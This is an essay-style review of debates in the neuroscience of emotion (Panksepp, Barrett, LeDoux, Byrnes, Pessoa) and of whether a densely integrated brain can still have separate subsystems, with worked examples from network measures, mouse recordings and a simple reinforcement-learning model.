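With 101 regions, the classifier is almost always right, yet the full "fear pattern" almost never occurs. This supports Clark-Polner and colleagues' point, but we would get the same numbers if all fear episodes shared one brain state and the scanner misread each region 40% of the time. We therefore can't determine from classification accuracy whether fear itself varies or only our measurements do.

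In 2020, Azari and colleagues, again including Barrett, compared analyses with and without emotion labels. Classifiers trained with the labels could find differences between the emotion categories, but when an algorithm grouped the data without labels, its groups didn't match the emotion words well. This favours Barrett's view, although noise can also hide real groups.

Panksepp had warned in 2007 that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) would miss the subcortical emotional activity he was looking for. Participants have to lie still, so they can't sob or lash out, and experimenters usually present brief stimuli that engage thought more than strong feeling. He also expected the slow, overlapping circuits below the cortex to be harder to see. He preferred positron emission tomography (PET), which averages activity over minutes and lets people get into an emotional state before the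 scan. In a PET study by Damasio and colleagues (2000), sadness, fear, anger and joy activated different subcortical areas, while activity in much of the neocortex fell. Barrett and colleagues replied that the two methods are equally suitable for studying emotion, including in the brainstem.

Panksepp proposed a test that didn't depend on the choice of scanner. Researchers would compare how strongly people feel a particular emotion with activity throughout the brain. He predicted that activity in central subcortical regions would rise with the feeling, while activity in the outer, more cognitive areas of the cortex would stay the same or fall. He thought most constructionist theories should predict the strongest increases in the cognitive areas.

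Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test for fear in 2021, using fMRI. They built a model from 67 people who rated their fear while looking at pictures, then tested it on groups of 20 and 31. Predicting the ratings well required many regions, including the periaqueductal grey and amygdala as well as the prefrontal cortex and insula. The fear pattern differed from those for general unpleasantness and for a learned threat.

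This result fits each theory at least in part. Panksepp would expect the periaqueductal grey to be involved, but not such a large contribution from the cortex, though he could reply that pictures rarely cause intense fear. LeDoux would expect felt fear to differ from the response to a threat. Barrett can argue that people who report fear have already categorised their experience, so a pattern specific to fear needn't be innate. An experiment to distinguish the theories would need to evoke strong emotions in participants whose concepts of fear differ.

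### Can innate reactions and learned concepts both be right?

Both sides can claim to have won another dispute, over facial expressions. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that some expressions are universal and belong to a small set of basic emotions. Theorists disagree about which emotions belong in the set. *Emotional practices part 1 affective neuroscience* (2020) lists six for Ekman, eight for the psychologist Silvan Tomkins and seven for Panksepp. Panksepp asked readers not to judge his theory by Ekman's evidence, and *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, a 2025 review, also treats Panksepp's and Ekman's views as different.

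In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes argues that Barrett and Ekman each attack an extreme position. Ekman argues against the idea that facial expressions are purely social conventions, and Barrett argues against the idea that each emotion word corresponds to one innate program. Any relationship between situations and facial expressions that is stronger than chance but less than perfect refutes both ideas.

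The methods also favour different answers. Ekman asked the Fore people of New Guinea to listen to a story about an emotion and pick the matching face. Better-than-chance answers show that expressions aren't arbitrary, but the story may teach participants the experimenter's category. Barrett's group asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces however they liked. If they don't make piles that match Ekman's six emotions, his categories may not be the natural ones for them, but the expressions could still be innate. Ekman's side also claims less than the view Barrett attacks. In a reply, the Paul Ekman Group notes that even Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions.

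Byrnes proposes that people have many innate behaviours, probably hundreds, including laughing, vomiting and the involuntary smile that tightens the muscles around the eyes. Specific groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem control these behaviours. Separately, people learn emotion concepts, which they store in the cortex and its connections with the thalamus. An emotion concept usually combines innate reactions with the situation in which they occur. Surprise and fear, for example, may involve nearly the same reactions and differ mainly in context. "Xenophobia" may describe general reactions to an enemy when the enemy is a foreigner.

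Byrnes compares this to anatomy. Languages divide the body differently, and few English speakers have a name for the bump at the base of the thumb, but everyone has the bump. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since naming the bump doesn't change it, whereas learning what sadness involves may change how a person behaves when sad. In his model, the steering subsystem often accepts a learned prediction and acts on it, so someone may cry partly because their brain has learned from experience to predict that they are about to cry.

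Some evidence fits this many-to-many relationship. The word "attack" covers both the angry attack that rats work to stop and the predatory bite that they work to start. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that "fear" also covers both freezing, which strongly involves the parasympathetic nerves that slow the heart, and flight, which doesn't. Conversely, the same group of hypothalamic cells in male mice can promote mating or attack.

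The proposal also explains why people disagree about babies. Byrnes says that "That dog is angry" can be a true statement about hormones and cell groups in the dog's brain, even if the dog has no concept of anger. The same would apply to a baby. The commenter objected that nobody can observe such a state in everyday life, and suspected that a two-month-old can't yet combine its signals into anger. But people often name hidden causes from their visible effects, as when they say someone has an infection. Byrnes's account of reactions and concepts doesn't answer the separate question of whether the baby feels angry.

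### What each side would still reject

Barrett accepts that some behaviours are innate, such as vomiting, freezing, running and fainting, but she would deny that a list of them explains even the innate half of an emotion. In her view, the brain uses its concepts to prepare the body before an event, so researchers can't study the reaction first and add the concept later. She says in her book that animals need emotion concepts to have emotions. She also told Byrnes that his version of the view she attacks was a caricature, and that she rejects weaker versions of it too.

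Panksepp would object to leaving feelings out, because he thought raw feeling was part of the innate system and didn't require a concept. He would probably also reject the idea of hundreds of separate behaviours, because each of his systems coordinates many reactions. In the FEAR system, for instance, the same state can produce freezing or flight, depending on its strength. He thought social constructionism was compatible with his theory, but only as an account of how learning elaborates the basic emotions.

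Byrnes and Panksepp make different predictions about this coordination. Researchers could test them by recording from many small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem while animals fight, flee, mate, play and care for their young. Panksepp's systems would be real units if the activity fell into about seven recurring combinations, but only names for loose collections of reactions if the groups combined differently in almost every situation. Byrnes could accommodate either result, so he would need to say in advance how independent his innate behaviours are.

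Barrett's view would be damaged most if an algorithm found the same few groups of emotional episodes in populations whose languages divide emotions differently. The algorithm would have to work from unlabelled recordings of individual episodes, and the groups would have to match fear, anger and sadness better than they matched pleasantness or arousal. Concepts could hardly be the source of groups that stayed the same across populations with different emotion concepts.

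The strongest evidence against Panksepp's claim about feelings would be repeated findings that precise stimulation of his systems in awake people produces complete emotional reactions that they don't feel. LeDoux's theory would be seriously weakened if a patient could still describe vivid fear after losing the prefrontal networks that LeDoux and Brown consider necessary for feeling it.

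## What does network neuroscience show about emotion and cognition?

Panksepp and Barrett disagree about how the brain produces emotions. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa doubts that emotion is a separate part of the brain's work. He argues that behaviour comes from large networks of cortical and subcortical regions, and that these networks are neither emotional nor cognitive. Brain-wide recordings partly support him, because information about choices, rewards and unpleasant events reaches much of the brain. But the recordings don't show whether all these regions do the same thing with the information, and the two-subsystem model depends mainly on the answer.

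### Pessoa's three principles

In the first half of the twentieth century, many neuroanatomists tried to divide the cortex into functional units by looking at its cells, and they expected each unit to have a specialised function (Aeon, *How the human brain is like a murmuration of starlings*). Pessoa rejects this approach in *The Entangled Brain* (2022). His journal summary of the book, also called *The Entangled Brain* (2023), gives three principles of brain organisation.

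Pessoa calls the first one massive combinatorial anatomical connectivity, meaning that signals can travel between two regions by many routes. *Emotion beyond brain regions*, an essay from around the time of his 2013 book *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, explains that the amygdala doesn't send fibres to every part of the prefrontal cortex, but that its signals can reach nearly all of it through one further connection there.

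However, short routes are easy to find in a densely connected brain. If each region sent fibres to 20 others and no two regions shared a target, two steps would reach 400 regions, more than anatomists usually distinguish in a mouse. Real regions share many targets, so the true number is lower. Still, a two-step route between regions is only weak evidence that one has much effect on the other.

The second principle is highly distributed functional coordination. The activity of two regions can rise and fall together even without a strong direct connection between them, and this relationship can change with the situation. Pessoa therefore thinks researchers need to measure functional connectivity as well as trace fibres.

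According to the third principle, networks are the brain's functional units. A region contributes to different processes depending on which other regions it works with, so asking what a single region does is often misleading. De Brigard's (2024) review of the book, *Luiz Pessoa’s The Entangled Brain*, lists two further principles, interaction through cortical–subcortical loops and connection with the body. The loops through the basal ganglia and the routes from the cortex to the adrenal gland fit these two principles well.

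Pessoa's main example is the extinction of fear after a signal stops predicting a shock. Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard, in *Not Every Thing Must Go*, describe the simple model he criticises. In that model, the thalamus supplies sensory information, the hippocampus supplies the context, the amygdala produces the emotional response, and the medial prefrontal cortex suppresses it. Pessoa objects that many more regions take part and that the amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex send signals to each other. Extinction may therefore depend on their joint activity in a way that a list of each region's separate job can't describe.

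### Regions with several functions

Pessoa calls the relationship between regions and functions many-to-many. One region contributes to several functions, and several regions contribute to the same function.

The amygdala helps animals learn about rewards as well as threats. In primates, it sends fibres to nearly every level of the visual cortex, so what an animal sees can depend on what matters to it. Calling the amygdala emotional and the visual cortex purely perceptual would therefore be misleading.

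The medial prefrontal cortex has a similar range of functions, contributing to fear extinction, struggling in water, competition and control of the internal organs. Pessoa describes such a region by its functional profile, meaning how strongly it takes part in each of several kinds of task. According to De Brigard, imaging work by Pessoa and others found that regions take part in many psychological functions to different degrees, and that their involvement depends on the task.

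These profiles are evidence against the idea that each region has one psychological function, but they leave two other possibilities. A region could perform one computation that many tasks need. The cerebellum, for instance, might adjust timing in movement, language and thought. Or a region could contain several groups of cells with more specific functions. In Warden and colleagues' rats, for example, prefrontal fibres to two targets had opposite effects on struggling. A scan that averages activity over the whole region would show only that the region is involved in struggling.

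### How to measure a network

A network is a set of nodes joined by links. In brain imaging, the nodes are usually regions, and a link means that the activity of two regions is correlated. A community is a group of nodes with more links among themselves than with the rest of the network. A hub is a node that has many links or an important position between other nodes.

The participation coefficient measures how evenly a node spreads its links across communities:

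participation coefficient = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of the node's links that go to one community. If a region has ten links and all ten go to one community, the coefficient is 1 − 1² = 0. If four go to one community and three go to each of two others, it is 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.66, close to the maximum of two thirds for three communities.

The result depends heavily on choices researchers make before they calculate it, such as how strong a correlation must be to count as a link (the threshold) and how finely an algorithm divides the network. In the invented example below, the brain activity is the same in the last three rows.

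| Links and communities | Links to each community | Participation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All links within one community | 10 | 0 |
| Low threshold, three communities | 4, 3, 3 | 0.66 |
| Low threshold, two of the communities merged | 4, 6 | 0.48 |
| High threshold, only the four strongest links kept | 4, 0, 0 | 0 |

The coefficient also depends on how researchers define the nodes. Suppose two neighbouring nuclei in the amygdala each have five links, and each nucleus is linked to a different community. Treated as separate nodes, each has a coefficient of 0. If a researcher treats the amygdala as one node, half of its links go to each community and its coefficient is 0.5. The amygdala would look like a place where two networks mix, even if no signal passed between the nuclei. This is a concern because parts of the amygdala resemble the cortex, and others resemble the striatum or hypothalamus.

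Many algorithms assign each node to only one community. Others find overlapping communities, in which a region can belong 50% to one network, 30% to another and 20% to a third. Pessoa thinks overlap is normal in the brain, and that regions also switch networks from moment to moment. In a single average over a ten-minute scan, a region that always belongs partly to two networks can look the same as one that switches between them.

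Pessoa accepts that clustering algorithms don't by themselves reveal the "true" subnetworks. He thinks different ways of dividing the brain give different views of how its regions depend on one another. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of arbitrary thresholds, but it makes his position harder to test. If every division is only a viewpoint, a division that separated emotional from cognitive regions wouldn't refute him. A result is more convincing if it holds across a range of thresholds and brain maps, or if it predicts what happens when researchers disturb a node.

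### Networks that reorganise under threat

In *Network Organization Unfolds over Time during Periods of Anxious Anticipation*, McMenamin, Langeslag, Pessoa and colleagues (2014) tested whether an emotional state changes the network itself. They scanned participants both when a mild electric shock was possible and when participants knew they were safe. They followed three networks over time: the salience network, which responds to events that matter to the person; the executive network, which supports demanding tasks; and the task-negative network, which is more active at rest. They also measured how these networks interacted with the amygdala and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis.

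Two of their measures describe the paths between nodes. A network's efficiency is high when only a few links separate most pairs of nodes. Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. In a chain of three nodes, for example, the middle node lies on the only path between the other two.

Under threat, the salience network briefly became more efficient, then less efficient for a sustained period. The amygdala became more central across all participants, while the bed nucleus's increase in centrality depended on how anxious people said they were. A fixed map with one "fear region" would not show these changes, and averaging over the whole threat period could hide the brief rise in efficiency.

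But a path in such a network is a chain of correlations, so signals may not travel along it. The amygdala could become more central without passing on more signals if another region drove it and its neighbours together. Head movement and breathing may also change when people expect a shock, and both can create correlations within one person's scan. In *Dynamics of Intersubject Brain Networks during Anxious Anticipation* (Najafi, Kinnison and Pessoa, 2017), participants watched two circles drift across a screen and received a shock if the circles touched. The researchers correlated activity in one person's brain with activity in other people's brains. This reduces the problem of movement and breathing, because one person's random movements are unlikely to match activity in someone else's brain.

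### Choices and rewards throughout the mouse brain

Electrodes in mice measure neural activity faster and more directly than a brain scan does. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups, recorded from 279 brain areas while mice performed the same task in 12 laboratories. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice and 699 insertions of fine multi-channel probes. The probes picked up 621,733 units, some of which combined several neurons, and 75,708 of the units passed strict tests for being single neurons.

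In each trial, a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. When the pattern was faint or absent, the mice could use their expectations, because it appeared on one side in 80% of trials for a while before the more common side switched.

The researchers trained a decoder, a statistical model used to infer an event from neural activity, on each of 201 regions. The decoders didn't account for correlations between the events. The mice turned the wheel correctly in about 81% of trials, so a decoder that could detect only the choice would still correctly identify the pattern's side about 81% of the time. A second analysis addressed this by testing individual neurons while holding the other events constant.

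| Event | Regions where the decoder succeeded | Regions with responsive neurons, other events held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | 40 | 19 |
| Direction of the choice | 172 | 120 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 | Not tested |

The mouse's choice was detectable in most regions just before it moved, with some of the strongest signals in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. The outcome was detectable almost everywhere. Both the learning part and the steering part therefore carry this information. This is consistent with Byrnes's model, in which learned actions have to reach the brainstem and rewards have to reach the regions that learn.

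The reward result is large but hard to interpret, because mice lick when they receive water. Activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second in close relation to the licking. Angelaki and colleagues couldn't separate reward from the movements of drinking, and they infer that movement contributed more than any abstract reward signal.

In its press release *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory says that the map challenges the traditional hierarchical view of the brain. That claim fits the widespread signals for choice better than it fits the responses to the pattern. The visual part of the thalamus distinguished left from right after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after 42, and two further visual areas after 57 and 78. Regions of the midbrain and hindbrain followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. A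 hierarchical account would predict these successive stages, at least for the first response.

The number of regions also depends on the analysis. A third method, which pooled neurons from all the recordings and held other events constant, found a difference between left and right patterns in 104 regions, compared with 19 in the test of individual neurons. Pooling can reveal signals too weak to detect in single neurons, but it can't show whether those signals affect anything.

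A decoder shows that information is present in a region, but other regions may not use it, so even a strong signal may have no effect on the task. Angelaki and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, silencing regions that seemed important for a decision sometimes changed behaviour very little. Another region may have taken over, or the signal may have been a copy that the animal didn't need. The map is therefore good evidence about where information goes, but it doesn't show which regions make the decision.

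### A puff of air in mice and people

The wheel task involves reward but was not designed to produce an emotion. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman, Liu and their colleagues (2025) instead studied a brief unpleasant event, a puff of air to the eye. People and mice blinked immediately, then kept the eye partly closed for longer. The people described the puffs as unpleasant. When they received ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from their experiences, they still blinked and knew the puffs were happening. But the longer closure decreased, and one person found the puffs "entertaining".

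The researchers then recorded brain activity in ten mice and in seven patients who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. In both species, a signal about the puff spread quickly through much of the brain, and a slower pattern of activity followed. Ketamine left the fast signal largely intact but shortened the slower activity.

In the mice, the slow activity built up over a series of eight puffs and took tens of seconds to fade. Kauvar and colleagues modelled the fading with a time constant, like the one for the aggressive state in the hypothalamus, and reproduced the effect of ketamine by shortening only the time constant in their model.

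These results support Pessoa's view that an emotional response can involve lasting activity in many regions. They also show that parts of a widespread response can behave differently. Most regions of the mouse brain responded quickly, but activity in the periaqueductal grey and some other midbrain regions soon faded, while activity in many frontal and limbic regions lasted longer. In the patients, ketamine changed the response in the insula, cingulate cortex, hippocampus and several other places but left it unchanged in many others.

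The evidence that the slow activity is the emotion itself is less certain. Ketamine also shortened the mice's brain responses to a neutral tone, so it seems to make many kinds of activity fade faster. Persistent activity may be necessary for an emotional response without being specific to it. The researchers identified the "emotion-like" pattern in mice by comparing activity before and after the puffs, and this comparison would pick up any lasting effect, including alertness or the effort of keeping an eye partly shut.

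Outside reactions were mixed. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust thinks the method overcomes an obstacle that has slowed research on emotion, according to The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people*. Barrett told WRVO (2025) that the experiment clearly shows how an experience can affect a creature's underlying mental state, but she was more cautious about what the sustained activity means.

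The study's biggest gap for the two-subsystem model is that it gives little information about what much of the steering subsystem was doing. In the patients, the researchers compared regions in the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, basal ganglia and thalamus. In the mice, their comparison of how long activity lasted included parts of the midbrain but none of the hypothalamic nuclei that control hunger, mating or attack.

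### What the critics accept and what they dispute

Most of Pessoa's critics agree with him about the anatomy. Druckmann and Rust, in *Unraveling the entangled brain*, accept that studying parts in isolation may often fail to explain how the brain works, but they want researchers to keep doing it. Recordings from single areas showed that some neurons keep firing while an animal holds something in memory, and that activity in others ramps up as the animal reaches a decision. Researchers could then ask how larger networks produce these patterns.

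Druckmann and Rust take their example from Druckmann's work on a motor area in mice that keeps a planned movement in memory. When experimenters disturbed this area, its memory activity recovered, partly because of support from the same area in the other hemisphere. Recordings from the area had revealed the memory signal, but explaining its stability meant including the interaction between the two hemispheres. Druckmann and Rust want network models to predict what happens when an area is disturbed, which is a much harder test than describing correlations.

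*Tangling with the Entangled Brain* (2023), a more supportive commentary, argues that neuroscientists recognise the brain as a complex system but mostly don't design their experiments accordingly. *Neural Field Continuum Limits and the Structure–Function Partitioning of Cognitive–Emotional Brain Networks* criticises Pessoa's earlier book for offering few new insights into how to quantify what networks do.

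Boone and colleagues dispute Pessoa's conclusions. He seems to hold that a network's functions can't be divided among its parts if nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. They answer that prediction and explanation are different aims. A mechanic may need several tests to find out why a car has broken down, even though its parts fully explain the fault. They also argue that a system with two-way connections can still be analysed into parts, and cite the loop that makes a cold animal shiver until it is warm.

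They also object to Pessoa's proposal to replace categories such as emotion, memory and attention with complex behaviours that evolution has shaped. If researchers give up the familiar categories, they may lose track of what they set out to explain. The networks that imaging reveals also rarely look like products of natural selection, so Pessoa needs to explain how evolution could have shaped them. Part of his answer is in the book's history of brain evolution, where he argues that old and new structures kept changing and formed new connections with each other. This explains why regions are so interconnected, but it doesn't show that selection acted on the particular networks seen in scans.

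Pessoa had already conceded in his earlier essay that the network approach is no panacea, that networks, like regions, don't have one function each, and that researchers shouldn't label them as if they did. De Brigard similarly doubts whether current network models would reveal the right units of the mind. He also doubts that neuroscientists should give up treating every brain area as a unit, and thinks parts of Pessoa's argument could be criticized as ambiguous.

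### Which claims fail and which remain untested

The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that emotion has a single centre, in the amygdala or anywhere else. It is also strong evidence against the ideas that each large region has one psychological function and that information about choices and outcomes stays within a few specialised regions. Imaging studies that looked for a separate region for each emotion failed for similar reasons. But some functions are much more localised than others. For example, few regions had individual neurons that clearly distinguished a pattern on the left from one on the right, and the visual areas responded first.

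Claims about computational roles are mostly untested, because the recordings show where information is but not how a region acquired it. The mice in the wheel task had finished training before the recordings began, so the map can't show which regions had useful responses from the start and which had to learn them. It also can't show where the value of the water comes from. A few innate circuits could register that a thirsty animal is drinking and send the result to the rest of the brain, or many regions could each compute the value separately. In both cases, recordings would detect the outcome nearly everywhere.

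The air puff could be used to test this because animals dislike it without training. Starting with a mouse's first puff, researchers could record from its hypothalamus, brainstem, amygdala and cortex, and then play a tone before each puff until the mouse learned to expect the puff. During some of the training, they could block the response to the puff in the brainstem cells that project to the amygdala, while leaving the sensory signal to the cortex intact. If the amygdala then failed to learn about the tone, the brainstem would be supplying a teaching signal that the other regions couldn't replace. If it learned normally, either other cells would be carrying the teaching signal or the amygdala could identify the puff as bad from the sensory signal.

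## Does integration rule out a division of labour?

Dense interaction between two brain regions doesn't by itself show that they lack separate roles. That conclusion also requires the premise that a part has its own role only if we can describe what it does with little reference to the rest of the system. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston calls this premise atomism and finds that critics often leave it unstated.

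Under atomism, explanation also runs in only one direction, from the functions of the parts to the behaviour of the whole. Three features of complex systems conflict with atomism: a part's function can change with events outside the part, depend on the timing of exchanges with other parts, and depend on the layout of the whole network. Burnston accepts that the brain has all three and that atomism is therefore false of it, but he argues that researchers can still assign different functions to different parts.

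He quotes Pessoa's 2008 definition, in which a system is decomposable if "each subsystem operates according to its own intrinsic principles, independently of the others". This combines two conditions, that a subsystem follows its own principles and that it operates independently. Pessoa's evidence that signals reach most of the brain counts against independence. The two-subsystem model needs the first condition, which a subsystem could still meet while constantly responding to the others.

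### How weak the links would have to be

The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon introduced near-decomposability in 1962. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but differences between rooms last for days.

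Because the rooms are only weakly linked, each behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each room is affected only by the overall temperature of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon allowed for some exceptions. For example, most industries in an economy trade heavily with only a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them.

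The brain partly fits this description. Hunger changes slowly and affects many regions in a general way, much as one room's temperature affects the next. The loops through the basal ganglia don't fit, because their signals can cross Byrnes's proposed boundary and return within tens of milliseconds. Such feedback makes it harder to treat a system as the sum of its parts, a problem that Bousquet and Slotine (2015) analyse mathematically in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*.

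The related idea of interactional complexity comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt's *Complexity and Organization* (1974), which starts from Simon's remark that someone who is a reductionist in principle may have to be a holist in practice. A system is interactionally simple if its parts interact only weakly across their boundaries, and complex if many strong interactions cross them. Whether a system counts as complex depends on where one draws the boundaries, so even if the brain is complex when divided into anatomical regions, it may be simple when divided another way.

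In an interactionally simple system, scientists can study each part separately and then work out what the whole does. In his post *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, Pessoa uses "emergence" for cases where this approach fails, again with fear extinction as his example.

### Changing one part and leaving the other's rule alone

*What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) proposes a different test, by which the parts of a mechanism are distinct if it is possible in principle to change how one behaves without changing the rules the others follow. If any change to one part's rule automatically changes another's, the proposed division is probably wrong.

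Woodward's main example is a block sliding down a slope. Greasing the slope changes the rule that relates friction to the force pressing the block against the surface, but not the rule for gravity's pull along the slope. The two forces therefore count as separate components, although they act on the same block at the same time. The test doesn't require the parts to be in different places or to interact weakly.

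The following invented example shows how this differs from Simon's condition. Two parts, A and B, update their activity in steps:

next A = 0.5 × A + 0.4 × B + noise

next B = 0.5 × B + 0.4 × A + noise

The two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. To find the correlation between A and B, we can follow their sum and their difference. The sum keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and the difference keeps 0.1. Each receives noise with a variance of 2, so their long-run variances are:

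variance of sum = 2 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 10.53

variance of difference = 2 / (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 2.02

Because A and B have equal variances, their correlation is (10.53 − 2.02) / (10.53 + 2.02), or about 0.68. A brain scan would show strong functional connectivity between them. But if an experimenter changes A, B still follows its own rule.

| Change to A | B's rule | Variance of B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
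| None | 0.5 × B + 0.4 × A + noise | 3.1 | 0.68 |
| A keeps only 0.2 of its own value | Same | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| A no longer receives B's signal | Same | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| A held at 10 | Same | 1.3 | None |

B's activity changes in every case because A's does. In the last case, B's average moves from 0 to 8. But someone who knew B's rule could have predicted each change. If holding A at 10 had also changed the 0.5 in B's rule, the division into A and B would have failed Woodward's test.

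The example also shows what Pessoa and other critics get right. Simon's condition fails here, because the link between the parts is almost as strong as each part's link to its own past. The table compares this system with one whose parts are only weakly linked.

| | Strong link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its own value that a part keeps | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Share of the other's value that it adds | 0.4 | 0.01 |
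| Change in B one step after A rises by 10 | 4 | 0.1 |
| A gap of 10 between A and B, one step later | 1 | 8.8 |
| Correlation | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Studying the strongly linked parts separately would also miss the memory they have as a pair. If A starts at 10 and gets no input from B, it falls to about 0.3 after five steps. If both start at 10 and stay connected, each is still at about 5.9. Neither part has this memory alone, so the pair shows emergence in the practical sense that Pessoa uses. We can calculate the memory from the two rules, but only if we include the links.

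A and B follow the same kind of rule, so the example shows only that strongly coupled parts can still follow separate rules. A division of labour also requires the rules to do different jobs, and neither correlations nor the strength of the connections can show that they do. In a brain that fails Simon's condition, the evidence for separate roles has to come from interventions.

Intervening on one brain region is difficult because disconnecting it can alter the synapses or general alertness of another. A changed response may therefore reflect damage caused by the experiment. Woodward requires only that a separate change be possible in principle and that a rule hold under some interventions, but researchers still need a case in which they can observe both.

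Failing the test is also less informative than passing it. Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that a system can have causes without being modular in the sense that Woodward and others require. Two pumps might share a power supply and have no controls of their own, so adjusting one also changes the other. One could still fill a tank while the other drained it. Similarly, if an experimenter couldn't alter the hypothalamus without altering how the striatum learns, the two regions might still have different roles but depend on a shared chemical signal.

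### Reward and learner in one loop

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI from which the two-subsystem model borrows, the reward code and the learner have different jobs, even though they influence each other continually and may run on the same chip. A program acts, the reward code scores the result, and the learner uses the score to change how the program acts next. The new actions then lead to different results and different scores.

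Suppose a program can press a left or a right button, and the reward is 1 for left and 0 for right. After long training, the learner's estimates of these rewards are also 1 and 0. An engineer then rewrites the reward code so that the reward is 0 for left and 1 for right. With a learning rate of 0.5, two presses of each button change the estimates to 0.25 for left and 0.75 for right, and the program now favours the right button. Rewriting the reward code led to new estimates for both buttons, although the learning rule stayed the same.

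The engineer could also keep the original reward code and install a learner that updates its estimates more slowly. The program would press the buttons in a different order and so collect different rewards, but a left press would still earn 1. The reward code and the learner pass Woodward's test even though their activity may be closely correlated. After successful training, the learner's prediction before each press almost always matches the reward that follows.

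The result depends on what counts as the learner's rule. If the rule is the learner's current preference for a particular button, changing the reward changes the rule, and the two parts aren't distinct. The rule stays the same if it is defined as the way the learner turns experience into preferences. The two-subsystem model requires this second definition because it defines the learning part by how that part acquires content.

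The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for such a system: the problem it solves (the computational level), the steps and representations it uses (the algorithmic level), and the parts that carry out those steps (the physical level). "Reward code" and "learner" are descriptions at the first two levels. Most evidence for dense wiring is about the physical level, so it can't directly refute either description.

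But separating the levels doesn't show that the model is true. With enough ingenuity, a theorist could describe almost any adaptive system as a learner pursuing a reward. We learn something about the brain from this description only if changing the supposed reward circuit has the effects that changing reward code would have. Engineers also usually write the reward code separately from the learner, but there is no reason evolution would have kept the two apart.

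### Looking for modules in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have no complete description of how the brain works against which to check their conclusions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied common neuroscience methods to a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor from early home computers. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and treated the start-up of each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a behaviour.

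The processor has a clear division of labour. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that control the other units. These units constantly exchange information. Neuroscience methods did not reveal this division of labour, which suggests that they do not reliably reveal one in a strongly integrated system.

| Method | Result | Actual situation |
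|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stopped all three games, 1,565 stopped none, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each area | Areas had different rhythms | The rhythms were by-products of the processing |
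| Test whether one area's past activity predicts another's | Found some real influences | Missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Found the clock and the read–write signal | Gave little insight into how the processor computes |

The connection map was essential for building the simulation, but analysing it didn't show how the processor worked. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data of the same kind may not be enough to understand the brain unless the methods improve.

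The study shows that failing to find a division of labour between the two subsystems is weak evidence that none exists, but it also weakens some of the evidence for one. A researcher who had never seen the processor's design might have concluded that it had a "Donkey Kong transistor". Similarly, if silencing a group of hypothalamic cells stops an animal from fighting, those cells may perform a more general operation that fighting happens to need. Interventions are therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the researcher also has to change the right thing and measure more than whether the whole behaviour survives.

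The comparison has limits. The processor has only one type of transistor and no randomness, its parts can't take over from one another after damage, and the simulation started the games but didn't play them. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naïve. They also suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that removing larger units might have shown a rough division of functions. Experiments that change one signal during a simple learning task come closer to these conditions than scans of people doing complex tasks.

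Jonas and Kording add that if researchers could guess the right structure, testing it would be fairly easy. The two-subsystem model is one such guess, and its value depends on whether it predicts the results of new interventions better than a model without the division.

### The philosophical case against decomposition

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, make a more fundamental objection. They say mechanistic explanation consists of decomposition, which divides a system's activity into operations, and localization, which assigns those operations to parts. They argue that some successful explanations in systems neuroscience use neither. If so, either we must broaden the idea of a mechanism to include them, or some biological explanations aren't mechanistic.

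Burnston describes cases in which the layout of a network and the way its activity changes over time explain a phenomenon. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf makes a related argument about network measures, such as the average number of steps between nodes. These measures can explain how fast a disease spreads through a population or where traffic builds up, without assigning a different job to each person or junction. If reward in the brain arose from the network in this way, no particular group of cells would supply it.

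The follow-up paper *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0* argues that decomposition fails because what parts do depends on context and on constraints that apply to the whole system, however researchers study it. It rejects the reply that the network methods themselves hide the parts by reducing every region to a node.

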